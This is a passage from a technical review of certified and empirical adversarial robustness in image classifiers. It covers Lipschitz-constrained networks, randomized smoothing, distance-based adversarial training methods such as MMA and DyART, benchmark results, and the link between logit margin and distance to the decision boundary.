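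- **Manifold optimization.** The optimizer starts with an orthogonal W and multiplies it by a small rotation at each step, so W stays orthogonal.

Luo and colleagues also review Björck orthogonalization, which gradually brings an existing matrix closer to orthogonal. Each round of the simplest version changes a stretching factor s to s(3 − s²)/2, so a factor of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98.

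The layers between the linear ones matter too. ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but it erases differences between negative values, so many 1-Lipschitz networks instead sort pairs of values or take the absolute value of some of them. Standard attention layers, the main component of transformers, have no finite Lipschitz constant because they multiply parts of the input by each other. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

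### From a margin to a radius

Suppose that a network whose logit vector has a Lipschitz constant of 1 gives a CIFAR-10 image the top two logits 0.9 and 0.3. The margin is 0.6, so

certified ℓ2 radius = 0.6/√2 ≈ 0.424,

which is just over 108/255. The calculation takes one pass through the network. If all nine other classes have a logit of 0.3, the softmax probability of the predicted class is only 17%, so the network isn't confident in the usual sense. Scaling up the logits would raise that probability but not the radius.

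A certificate proves that the prediction is stable, not that it is correct. Certified accuracy at a radius ε is therefore the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. A network's true robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack.

With two classes and a single score, the certificate can in principle equal the true distance. *Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) considers the signed distance function, which is the distance from each input to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. With this function as the score, the logit margin equals the distance. The function is 1-Lipschitz, and no other 1-Lipschitz score with the same boundary gives larger certificates. However, writing it down for the most accurate classifier requires already knowing that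 classifier's boundary.

### The loss and its temperature

Béthune and colleagues argue that 1-Lipschitz networks can represent any decision boundary that an ordinary network can, because dividing an ordinary network's logits by its Lipschitz constant makes it 1-Lipschitz without changing any prediction. They were responding to critics who argue that limiting the slope reduces accuracy. They also trained a 1-Lipschitz network to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels to show that such networks can learn complicated boundaries.

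This answers the objection about accuracy alone, but dividing the logits doesn't make the certificates larger. To have large certificates, an accurate network also needs a boundary far from the data and a score that changes at close to the maximum rate between the data and the boundary. Whether training finds such a network depends partly on the loss.

Béthune and colleagues proved that an ordinary network's Lipschitz constant goes to infinity as training drives its loss to zero. When they trained such a network on MNIST, the spectral norm of its weights grew fivefold over 25 epochs while validation accuracy stayed around 99%. A 1-Lipschitz network can't keep scaling up its logits, so training has to trade off fitting some examples against fitting others.

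The compromise depends on the temperature τ, which here multiplies the logits before the softmax (many papers divide by it instead). With two classes, an example with margin m affects the weight updates in proportion to 1/(1 + e^(τm)). The table compares an example close to the boundary with one farther away.

| τ | Influence of an example with margin 0.1, relative to one with margin 1 |
|---|---|
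| 0.1 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 1.8 |
| 10 | About 5,900 |

When τ is small, all examples count almost equally, so training increases the average margin even if this puts some examples on the wrong side of the boundary. Béthune and colleagues proved that in the extreme case the classifier can be barely better than guessing, even when the classes don't overlap. When τ is large, training concentrates on examples that are misclassified or nearly so, which raises accuracy but does little to move the boundary farther from other examples. A large τ also widens the gap between training and test accuracy.

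Most software sets τ to 1 by default, and Béthune and colleagues partly blame this for the poor reputation of 1-Lipschitz networks. With a tuned loss, a network with only 0.4 million parameters reached 88.2% validation accuracy on CIFAR-10. But across all the losses they tried, the settings with the highest clean accuracy had lower robust accuracy.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives a certificate without restricting the network's layers. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) builds a smoothed classifier from any base classifier. The smoothed classifier predicts the class that the base classifier chooses most often when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every input value.

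Let p_A be the probability of the most common class under this noise and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier's prediction can't change within an ℓ2 radius of

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the normal quantile, the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the quantiles are 2.326 and −2.326, so R is about 1.16.

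The formula can be derived from the case of a flat boundary. If the boundary is at distance D, the noisy input stays on the original side with probability Φ(D/σ), so a probability of 0.99 with σ = 0.5 implies D = 0.5 × 2.326 ≈ 1.16. Cohen and colleagues proved that a flat boundary is the worst case, meaning that any other base classifier with the same two probabilities gives a smoothed classifier that is at least as robust. No larger radius can therefore follow from those probabilities alone.

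The formula is also a Lipschitz certificate. If each class's score is Φ⁻¹ of its probability under noise, each score has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. When each logit has a Lipschitz constant of at most K, a margin of m guarantees a distance of at least m/(2K). Setting K = 1/σ gives σm/2, which equals R.

The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, and the base classifier may still have a decision boundary very close to the image. The smoothed classifier must also classify images under heavy noise. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of about 28, or 24 times the radius in the example. More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the image, as the ImageNet results of Cohen and colleagues show.

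| ℓ2 radius | Best σ | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 37% | 57% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 19% | 57% |
| 3 | 1 | 12% | 44% |

Smoothing is also slow, because one can only estimate p_A by running the base classifier on many noisy copies of the input. Suppose σ is 0.5 and every copy gets the same label. At 99.9% confidence, 1,000 copies give a lower bound of 0.9931 on p_A and a radius of 1.23. With 100,000 copies, the radius is only 1.91.

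Newer methods remove much of the noise with a diffusion model before classifying the image, so they can use a strong pretrained classifier. The classifier in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) has 88.6% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images. But the denoiser can misestimate the noise and leave errors in the image. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trains the classifier to handle these errors, and reports the best ℓ2 certified accuracies up to that time on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

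### Certified accuracy and scale

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) has the best results among 1-Lipschitz networks. Earlier designs were hard to scale up because constructing orthogonal matrices from unconstrained weights takes a lot of computation, especially for convolutions. LipNeXt uses manifold optimization instead. The rotation at each training step is small, so a few terms of the exponential series approximate it well, and a correction after every epoch removes the accumulated error. LipNeXt also replaces convolutions with operations that shift some values to neighbouring positions, which preserves the vector's norm.

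The table gives CIFAR-10 results in percent, including results for two earlier networks that Hu and colleagues use for comparison. The radii are ℓ2 distances of about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42. Some of the networks were also trained on images from a diffusion model.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley (2021) | 21 million | No | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 |
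| BRONet (2025) | 68 million | No | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | No | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | Yes | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

On CIFAR-10, larger models and extra data have closed most of the gap in clean accuracy between Lipschitz-constrained and standard networks. The largest LipNeXt reaches 92.7%, close to the 93.8% that Yang and colleagues measured for a much older standard network. Certified accuracy at large radii has improved less. Without generated images, quadrupling the number of parameters lowered certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255, which Hu and colleagues attribute to robust overfitting. With generated images, doubling the number of parameters raised clean accuracy by 4.5 points but certified accuracy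 at that radius by only 0.9.

Constraining a network's Lipschitz constant still lowers accuracy considerably on ImageNet. A LipNeXt with two billion parameters has 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. Another, trained for a radius of 1, has 41.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy at that radius. Randomized smoothing had already reached 37% certified accuracy at radius 1 in 2019, although its guarantee is probabilistic and requires many more passes through the network. On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, making the network four times as wide raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%, with no sign of levelling off. Adding depth stopped helping at about 64 layers.

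Accuracy under attack is higher than certified accuracy. Rice and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network kept 71.6% accuracy under PGD at an ℓ2 budget of 128/255. Its robust accuracy must be at least as high at the smaller budget of 108/255, where LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 55.8%, so the gap by this measure is at least 15.8 points. Part of the gap may be a real difference in robustness between the two networks. The rest comes from adversarial examples that PGD missed and from images that LipNeXt classifies robustly but that can't be certified.

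These ℓ2 certificates offer little protection against ℓ∞ attacks. In 3,072 dimensions, an ℓ2 radius of 108/255 covers ℓ∞ changes of only about 2/255, a quarter of the usual budget. For ℓ∞ certificates, researchers more often train ordinary ReLU networks to have tight bounds under bound propagation. Training on the bounds alone reduces clean accuracy. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) lessen this drop in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* by also training the network to match the output of an adversarially trained one. Simple interval bounds work better in training than tighter ones, apparently because tighter bounds make the loss harder to optimize.

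### Detecting adversarial inputs by their margin

A known Lipschitz constant also limits how confident a network can be about an adversarial example. Suppose that a perturbation of ℓ2 length ε changes the prediction from class A to class B. The gap between their logits was at least the original margin in A's favour and is now at least the new margin in B's favour. It has therefore changed by at least the sum of the two margins, and it can change by at most √2Lε. So

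margin of the adversarial example ≤ √2Lε − margin of the original.

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses this inequality to reject suspicious inputs. The detector has no access to the original input's margin, but that margin can't be negative, so rejecting every input with a margin below √2Lε catches every successful attack within the budget (apart from exact ties). With L = 1 and ε = 0.3, the threshold is 0.42.

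On SortNet, a 1-Lipschitz network for CIFAR-10, the detector also rejected 31.5% of unaltered images at ε = 0.3 and 95% at ε = 1. Zhang and colleagues report that rejecting images whose certified radius is below ε gave a rate of 59% at ε = 0.3. But a margin below √2Lε is equivalent to a certified radius below ε, so the detector's lower rate must come from how they calculated the radius and not from the inequality.

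For ordinary pretrained networks, Zhang and colleagues replace L with a local estimate. Their detector perturbs the input and measures how quickly the margin changes. On a CIFAR-10 network with standard training, it rejected every adversarial example they tested at ε = 0.1, along with about 30% of unaltered images. At ε = 0.5, it rejected about 93% of unaltered images, but adversarially training the network reduced this to 32% for one version of the detector. On ImageNet, detection took 0.2 to 0.4 seconds per image, compared with 3.8 seconds for a detector based on randomized smoothing.

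With a local estimate, the guarantee holds only if the estimate is large enough for the particular pair of original and adversarial images. In the test at ε = 0.1, it was large enough for about 75% of the adversarial examples. Checking this requires the original image, which a deployed detector doesn't have, so the detector can't identify which of its decisions have a guarantee.

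## Can training maximize the distance directly?

Limiting a network's Lipschitz constant moves the decision boundary away from the images indirectly, by making the logits change slowly everywhere. Training can also search around each image for points where the network fails and adjust the weights to correct the predictions there. Adversarial training does this within a fixed distance of each image. Later methods estimate each image's distance to the boundary and try to increase it. These methods can increase the distances, but under strong attacks the best of them does only slightly better than ordinary adversarial training.

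### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Adversarial training looks for the weights θ that

minimize the average over training examples of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(x + δ, y; θ).

Each training step approximates the inner maximum by running PGD on a batch of images, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. With a ten-step attack, this takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary training step, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

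For a two-class linear classifier, the inner maximum has an exact solution. Suppose the label y is +1 or −1 and there is no constant term, so that the margin is y(w·x). As before, the worst ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε lowers this margin by ε‖w‖₁. With the logistic loss, adversarial training therefore minimizes

Σ ln(1 + exp(−(yᵢ w·xᵢ − ε‖w‖₁))).

This is ordinary training with ε‖w‖₁ subtracted from every margin. In the earlier example with w = (3, 4) and x = (2, 1), a budget of 0.5 reduces the margin from 10 to 10 − 0.5 × 7 = 6.5, which is the robust margin from the bounds on robust error. Scaling up the weights therefore lowers the loss on examples farther than ε from the boundary and raises it on closer ones.

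Feng and Paudice (2026) proved in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* that gradient descent with any constant step size converges in direction if some linear classifier keeps every training example more than ε from its boundary. The weights approach the direction that maximizes the smallest value of yᵢ w·xᵢ − ε‖w‖₁ among weight vectors of ℓ2 length 1. A 2020 proof required step sizes that shrink exponentially with the square root of the number of dimensions. The error in the direction shrinks slowly, like ln(ln t)/ln t after t steps.

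This direction doesn't necessarily give the largest ℓ∞ distance, because the weights still have a fixed ℓ2 length. For example, if the training set has a positive example at (2, 1) and a negative one at (−2, −1), the limiting direction is (2 − ε, 1 − ε) for any budget ε below 1.

| Budget ε | Limiting direction of w | ℓ∞ distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard training) | (2, 1) | 1.67 |
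| 0.5 | (3, 1) | 1.75 |
| 0.9 | (11, 1) | 1.92 |
| From 1 to just under 2 | (1, 0) | 2 |

The largest possible distance is 2, and training reaches it only if the budget is at least 1. With a small budget, training moves the boundary in the right direction but not all the way to the best position.

### TRADES

Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced TRADES in 2019. They split robust error into ordinary mistakes and correctly classified inputs that lie within ε of the boundary. The training loss has a term for each:

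loss on the unchanged image + β × (the largest divergence, within the budget, between the network's probabilities for the image and for its perturbed version).

The second term penalizes changes in the prediction and doesn't use the label. The constant β sets how much robustness counts relative to clean accuracy.

The TRADES loss can be lower for less confident predictions. Suppose there are two classes and β is 5. If the worst perturbation lowers one network's probability for the correct class from 90% to 60%, the total loss is about 1.24. If a second network's probability falls from 70% to 60%, the loss is only about 0.46. The second network has a smaller logit margin on the unchanged image, but its loss is lower because its output changes less under the perturbation.

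### When the budget is larger than the distance

Lowering the worst-case loss within a budget doesn't always move the boundary away. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, proved that the effect depends on how the budget ε compares with the image's current distance d. Measure the loss by the logit margin, and suppose that an update improves the smallest margin within the budget. Then:

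- If ε equals d, the distance doesn't decrease.
- If ε is less than d, a lower bound on the distance doesn't decrease.
- If ε is greater than d, the same holds only for an upper bound.

To see why, let μ be the smallest margin within the budget ε before the update. The shortest perturbation that lowers the margin to μ is then within the budget. After the update, every perturbation that lowers the margin to μ exceeds the budget, so the shortest one is longer than before. If ε is less than d, μ is positive. A path from the image then reaches margin μ before it reaches the boundary, where the margin is zero, so the length of the shortest perturbation is a lower bound on d. If ε is greater than d, μ is negative and the path crosses the boundary before reaching margin μ, so the length is an upper bound on d.

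The table shows two updates to a network that can be attacked in only one direction, with an attack budget of 1. Both updates improve the worst margin within that budget but reduce the distance to the decision boundary.

| | Margin after moving by t | Worst margin within the budget | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant boundary, before | 2 − t | 1 | 2 |
| Distant boundary, after | 4 − 2.8t | 1.2 | 1.43 |
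| Nearby boundary, before | 0.5 − t | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Nearby boundary, after | 0.2 − 0.6t | −0.4 | 0.33 |

In the first case, the lower bound at least keeps the boundary outside the budget, but in the second, the boundary can move closer to the image. This is a problem for images that start out near the boundary, because their distance most needs to increase.

The theorem suggests that large budgets interfere with training early on, when most distances are small. When Ding and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 24/255 from the start, its clean accuracy was 10.9%, about the same as guessing. Raising the budget gradually from zero over the first 50 epochs gave 58.4% clean accuracy and 41.1% robust accuracy at 8/255.

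### MMA training

Max-margin adversarial (MMA) training gives each image its own budget, equal to its estimated distance. The ideal objective is to minimize

the sum over correctly classified images of max(0, d_max − d(x)) + β × the sum of ordinary losses over misclassified images.

An image stops contributing to the first sum once its distance reaches d_max. d(x) is the result of a search, so one can't simply differentiate it with respect to the weights.

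Ding and colleagues proved that training can increase the distance from an input x to the decision boundary using only the loss at the nearest boundary point, x + δ*, where δ* is the shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary. A suitable gradient step on that loss increases the distance, including for ReLU networks, provided that the nearest boundary point is unique. At x + δ* the correct class ties with another, so an update that raises the correct class's lead there puts the point inside the correct region, and the boundary has to move away from x.

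In practice, the method approximates this in several steps:

1. Run PGD on the image, using the distance found for it last time as the budget.
2. Search along the line through the image and the resulting point for the place where the prediction changes.
3. If that place is closer than d_max, include it in the training batch with the image's correct label.
4. Update the weights on a loss that gives these boundary points a weight of two-thirds and the unchanged images a weight of one-third. Misclassified images contribute only their ordinary loss.

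The search replaces the highest rival logit with a smooth function of all the rival logits, which is never smaller than the highest one. With ten classes, it exceeds that logit by at most ln 9 (about 2.2), so the resulting boundary is somewhat closer than the real one. Another reason to include the loss on unchanged images is that, without it, the loss around the images became so flat that PGD had difficulty finding the boundary.

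Ding and colleagues measured ℓ2 distances for 500 random CIFAR-10 training images. After ordinary adversarial training with a budget of 2.5, 37.8% of the images had distances below 0.05. With MMA and a d_max of 3, the share was 20.4%. Their definition gives misclassified images a distance of zero, so both shares probably include some misclassified images. Ordinary adversarial training also pushed some distances beyond 2.5, which fits the theorem, since distances that are already large can keep growing while the others stay small.

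They also trained networks against ℓ∞ perturbations. They tested each network with PGD from ten random starting points and with 310 attacks designed for the other networks. The table gives accuracies in percent.

| Training | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, ε = 8/255 | 85.14 | 67.73 | 46.47 | 12.33 | 1.56 |
| Adversarial, ε = 16/255 | 68.86 | 57.99 | 46.09 | 22.73 | 7.01 |
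| MMA, d_max = 12/255 | 88.59 | 67.96 | 43.42 | 11.45 | 1.43 |
| MMA, d_max = 32/255 | 84.36 | 64.82 | 47.18 | 18.91 | 4.77 |
| TRADES | 84.92 | 70.96 | 52.92 | 18.23 | 3.57 |

MMA was much less sensitive to its main setting, d_max, than ordinary adversarial training was to its budget. Doubling the budget lowered clean accuracy by 16 points, while nearly tripling d_max lowered it by only four. But at 8/255, TRADES was 5.7 points more robust than the better MMA network, with about the same clean accuracy. MMA was more robust than TRADES only at large budgets, and only slightly.

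### Why the MMA result fell

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) report that AutoAttack reduced the MMA network's robust accuracy at 8/255 from 47.18% to 41.44%. They also ran some of the component attacks both untargeted, to cause any mistake, and targeted, with a separate attempt for each wrong class. The table compares the MMA network with an early adversarially trained network by Madry and colleagues.

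| Robust accuracy (%) | MMA | Madry and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Originally reported | 47.18 | 47.04 |
| APGD on the usual loss, untargeted | 50.12 | 44.75 |
| APGD on logit differences, untargeted | 50.26 | 46.03 |
| APGD on logit differences, targeted | 41.74 | 44.28 |
| FAB, untargeted | 47.18 | 45.41 |
| FAB, targeted | 42.47 | 44.75 |
| Square | 55.53 | 53.10 |
| AutoAttack | 41.44 | 44.04 |

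Almost all of the drop comes from the targeted attacks. Switching APGD to its targeted version lowered the MMA network's accuracy by 8.5 points and the other network's by less than two. An untargeted attack can get stuck pursuing a promising rival class, even when the boundary with a different class is close enough to cross.

MMA's own search for the boundary was untargeted, which may explain this weakness. Training may have moved away the parts of the boundary that an untargeted search finds and left others close. Neither paper tests this explanation. Ding and colleagues had also tried a gradient-free attack on 100 images, but it found nothing that PGD had missed.

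The robust accuracy of an MMA network trained for ℓ2 perturbations fell much less, from 66.18% to 66.09% at a budget of 0.5. TRADES had a robust accuracy of 53.08% under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, just under 8/255, so the gap between TRADES and MMA roughly doubled.

### Weighting images by estimated distance

Another approach keeps the fixed budget but gives more weight to images near the boundary. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) argues that even large networks have trouble fitting adversarial examples of every image, so training should concentrate on the vulnerable ones. Its method, GAIRAT, counts the steps κ for which an image keeps its correct label during a PGD attack of K steps. It then multiplies the image's adversarial loss by

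ω = (1 + tanh(λ + 5(1 − 2κ/K)))/2,

where λ is a setting. With λ = 0, an image that is misclassified from the start has a weight close to 1. An image that fails halfway through the attack has a weight of 0.5, and one that survives every step has a weight of about 0.00005. The most vulnerable images therefore count about 22,000 times as much as the safest.

GAIRAT is less robust than reported. Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, multiplied the logits by 10 while computing the attack, which reduced GAIRAT's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD from 53.76% to 43.89%. The same change weakened the attack against an ordinary adversarially trained network, whose accuracy rose from 46.73% to 52.61%. Running PGD for 200 steps without rescaling barely affected GAIRAT's accuracy.

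In earlier cases of gradient masking the logits were too large, but here the attack needed larger ones. One likely reason is that GAIRAT gives safe images almost no weight, so training does little to enlarge their logit margins. Suppose that the correct class's logit is 1, one rival's is 0.8 and the other eight are 0. The gradient of the usual loss weights each rival by its probability, so the strongest rival gets only 22% of the weight given to wrong classes. Multiplying the logits by 10 raises this to 99.7%, which points the attack toward the class most likely to overtake the correct one.

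A GAIRAT network trained with additional images reportedly reached 59% accuracy under AutoAttack. But Croce and Hein had measured 59.53% for an earlier network trained with additional images and without GAIRAT's weighting, so the result isn't evidence that the weighting helps.

### Controlling how the boundary moves

Xu and colleagues asked how each training step moves the boundary relative to individual images. Let x̂ be the boundary point nearest to x, and let θ′ be the rate at which training changes the weights. The distance then changes at the rate

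speed = (∇_θ m(x̂)·θ′) / ‖∇ₓm(x̂)‖_q.

The numerator is how fast training raises the logit margin at the current boundary point. The denominator is how steeply the margin changes with the input there. If training raises the margin by 0.1 per unit of time and the slope is 5, the boundary moves away from the image by 0.02 per unit of time. A negative speed means the boundary is approaching the image.

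They computed these speeds for one step of ordinary adversarial training on each of their two partly trained networks. The step moved the boundary closer to 28.8% of the correctly classified images within 8/255 of it in one network, and to 29.4% in the other. This made those images more vulnerable, even though the step had used them for training.

Their method, DyART, adds a penalty on small distances to the ordinary loss:

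h(d) = e^(−αd)/α if d is less than r₀, and 0 otherwise.

The penalty falls more steeply at small distances, so training reduces it more by moving the boundary away from the closest images. DyART computes the penalty's gradient with the speed formula, which also works for the ℓ∞ norm. MMA's update leaves out the division by the slope, so it doesn't follow the true gradient of the distance. DyART finds boundary points with a modified version of FAB. Like MMA, it uses a smooth approximation that slightly underestimates the distance.

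On CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues set α to 3 and the cutoff r₀ to 16/255. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an image at the decision boundary has only about 21% more influence through h than one just inside the cutoff. The cutoff therefore concentrates training on vulnerable images more than the exponential does.

DyART did change how the boundary moved. In the partly trained standard network, the boundary moved closer to 29.2% of the images within 4/255 of it under adversarial training, and to 15.3% under DyART. The next table compares fully trained networks with the same architecture under AutoAttack. MAIL, which weights images by logit margin, is combined here with TRADES.

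| Training | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 85.65 | 71.24 | 53.20 | 16.12 |
| TRADES | 82.92 | 70.68 | 54.28 | 21.59 |
| MMA | 83.22 | 64.42 | 44.02 | 13.78 |
| GAIRAT | 86.59 | 64.64 | 38.16 | 7.55 |
| MAIL with TRADES | 83.96 | 69.11 | 50.14 | 16.98 |
| DyART | 85.55 | 71.73 | 54.69 | 20.79 |

At 8/255, DyART was 1.5 points more robust than adversarial training, with almost the same clean accuracy. It beat TRADES by only 0.4 points in robustness, but by 2.6 points in clean accuracy. MMA and GAIRAT were far behind all three. The results support DyART's more careful treatment of distance, but the gain is small compared with the gains from better training recipes. Adversarial training reached 53.20% robust accuracy here, compared with 44.04% for the network by Madry and colleagues. Early stopping and weight averaging probably account for part of that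 difference.

DyART also had the highest robust accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset of small photographs. At 8/255 it reached 18.02%, compared with 16.46% for adversarial training.

### What produced the best results

Scale has contributed more to the robustness of the best networks than better measures of distance have. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the leading networks on RobustBench as of July 2026. The leader in every category used MeanSparse, a method that modifies a trained network by suppressing small variations in its internal features around their averages. The leaderboard had no entries newer than 2024, and it didn't include AdvXL, which scores higher on ImageNet.

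| Dataset and budget | Network | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | MeanSparse | 93.6 | 75.28 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | MeanSparse | 95.51 | 87.28 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | MeanSparse | 75.13 | 44.78 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | MeanSparse | 78.80 | 62.12 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | AdvXL | 83.9 | 71.0 |

On CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues had already reached 74% with the TRADES loss at a fixed budget, about three points above the previous record. They trained on 300 million images from generative models, whereas CIFAR-10 itself has only 60,000. To choose the size of the network and the dataset, they trained many smaller networks and fitted a formula of the form

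loss = A/N^a + B/D^b + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and B and E depend on the quality of the generated images. The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect images. Getting close to that limit with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as their best network used.

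*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents AdvXL, a network with a billion parameters trained on more than a billion captioned images from the web. Training began with weak attacks on small images, then moved to a much shorter stage with stronger attacks on larger ones. In tests on a smaller network, halving the width and height of the initial images cut computation by three-quarters and lowered robust accuracy by only two points. Although AdvXL was trained only against ℓ∞ attacks, the paper also reports 70.4% accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 2.

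Distance-based training can also use generated images. DyART reached 63.89% robust and 93.69% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 when trained with them. Its robust accuracy was about ten points below Bartoldson and colleagues' result, but the networks and training data also differed, so we can't infer much about the methods themselves from this gap.

Robust networks are still less accurate on clean inputs. Bunzel compared the ten most robust networks in each category with the best standard network. On average, their clean accuracy was 5.9 points lower on CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ attacks and 13.1 points lower on ImageNet. Part of the gap comes from differences in architecture. Among adversarially trained ImageNet networks at all levels of robustness, the average gap to a standard network with the same architecture was 8.5 points.

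### Can the distance be too large?

Tramèr and colleagues (2020) argued in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that training for robustness can make networks keep the same prediction when an input's true label changes. Let D(x) be the distance from an image to the nearest input with a different true label. If the network's distance to the boundary is greater than D(x), it makes the same prediction for both inputs, so one of the two predictions must be wrong. The best distance for that image is therefore at most D(x), and increasing it further only replaces one kind of error with another.

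If the allowed perturbation is large enough, no classifier can be both accurate and robust. With pixel values from 0 to 1, for example, an ℓ∞ change of 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey. Robustness tests on MNIST commonly allow a change of 0.3, which can reduce the contrast between black and white from 1 to 0.4.

The usual budget for CIFAR-10 is much smaller, but it may already be too large for some images. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the images that AutoAttack had produced against their best network. They estimate from this small study that about 10% of the attacked images no longer fit their original labels. In one case, people no longer agreed that the picture showed a horse, but a robustness test would still count "horse" as the only correct answer.

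This is compatible with the finding by Yang and colleagues that a boundary could lie more than 27/255 from every CIFAR-10 training image, because they measured the gaps between existing photographs with different labels. An image can stop looking like its own class without matching a photograph of another class, so D(x) can be much smaller than those gaps suggest.

The objection is a reason to limit the distance, but it doesn't explain most of the remaining vulnerability. The best CIFAR-10 network falls roughly 25 percentage points short of perfect robust accuracy. If 10% of attacked images no longer match their original labels, they account for at most 10 of those points. On many other images, the boundary is still closer than it needs to be.

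MMA and DyART stop increasing an image's distance at a cutoff, but they use the same cutoff for every image and don't estimate D(x). In the MMA network above, the cutoff was 32/255, four times the budget at which some images stop fitting their labels. Bartoldson and colleagues recommend restricting attacks to perturbed images that still fit their labels. Robustness would then depend on the distance to the nearest mistake, which can be larger than the distance to the decision boundary.

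## Does a larger logit margin go with a larger distance in adversarially trained networks?

In most adversarially trained image networks, images with larger logit margins tend to lie farther from the decision boundary. The relationship is strong enough that the margins from a single pass through the network can be used to identify most of the images whose classification an attack could change. However, the relationship is not guaranteed to hold, and it is weakest in two networks that were trained to increase the distance directly.

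### Margin consistency

Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, call a network margin-consistent if ranking inputs by logit margin gives the same order as ranking them by distance to the decision boundary. Their version of the logit margin needs no label, so a large margin can mean that a wrong prediction is stable.

Kendall's rank correlation measures how close a network comes to this property. It is the share of input pairs that the two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Take four inputs:

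| Input | Logit margin | ℓ∞ distance |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3/255 |
| B | 2 | 9/255 |
| C | 3 | 6/255 |
| D | 5 | 14/255 |

Of the six pairs, only B and C are out of order, so the correlation is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

An input is fragile here if its distance is no larger than the perturbation budget. At 4/255 only A is fragile, and a logit margin cutoff of 1.5 separates it from the rest. At 8/255 both A and C are fragile, but no cutoff separates them from the rest, because any cutoff high enough to include C also includes B, which is robust.

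Ngnawé and colleagues proved that this is the general situation. A cutoff that perfectly separates fragile from robust inputs exists at every budget exactly when the network is margin-consistent. The argument has two directions:

- Suppose the network is margin-consistent. Among the fragile inputs, find the one with the largest distance and use its logit margin as the cutoff. Every other fragile input has a distance no larger than this one's, so its logit margin is no larger either. Every robust input has a larger distance and therefore a larger logit margin.
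- Suppose two inputs are out of order, as B and C are. Set the budget to the smaller of their distances. The closer input is then fragile and the other is robust, but the robust one has a logit margin that is no larger, so any cutoff that catches the fragile input catches both.

### Measurements on 32 networks

Ngnawé and colleagues measured the correlation in 19 networks for CIFAR-10 and 13 for CIFAR-100, most of them from RobustBench. For each network, they used FAB to estimate the ℓ∞ distance from each of the 10,000 test images to the decision boundary. To check the estimates, they calculated the share of images that were correctly classified and farther than 8/255 from the boundary, and compared it with AutoAttack's robust accuracy. The two differed by an average of 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on CIFAR-100.

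The correlations ranged from 0.28 to 0.82 on CIFAR-10, with a median of 0.74, and from 0.74 to 0.85 on CIFAR-100. At a correlation of 0.74, the input with the larger logit margin is also farther from the decision boundary in about 87% of pairs.

The next table shows how well the logit margin detects images that are fragile at 8/255. AUROC is the probability that a random fragile image has a smaller logit margin than a random robust one, so guessing would score 50%. The last column gives the share of robust images that the detector wrongly flags when its cutoff is high enough to catch 95% of the fragile ones.

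| Network | Correlation | AUROC | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary adversarial training | 0.75 | 95.4% | 23.2% |
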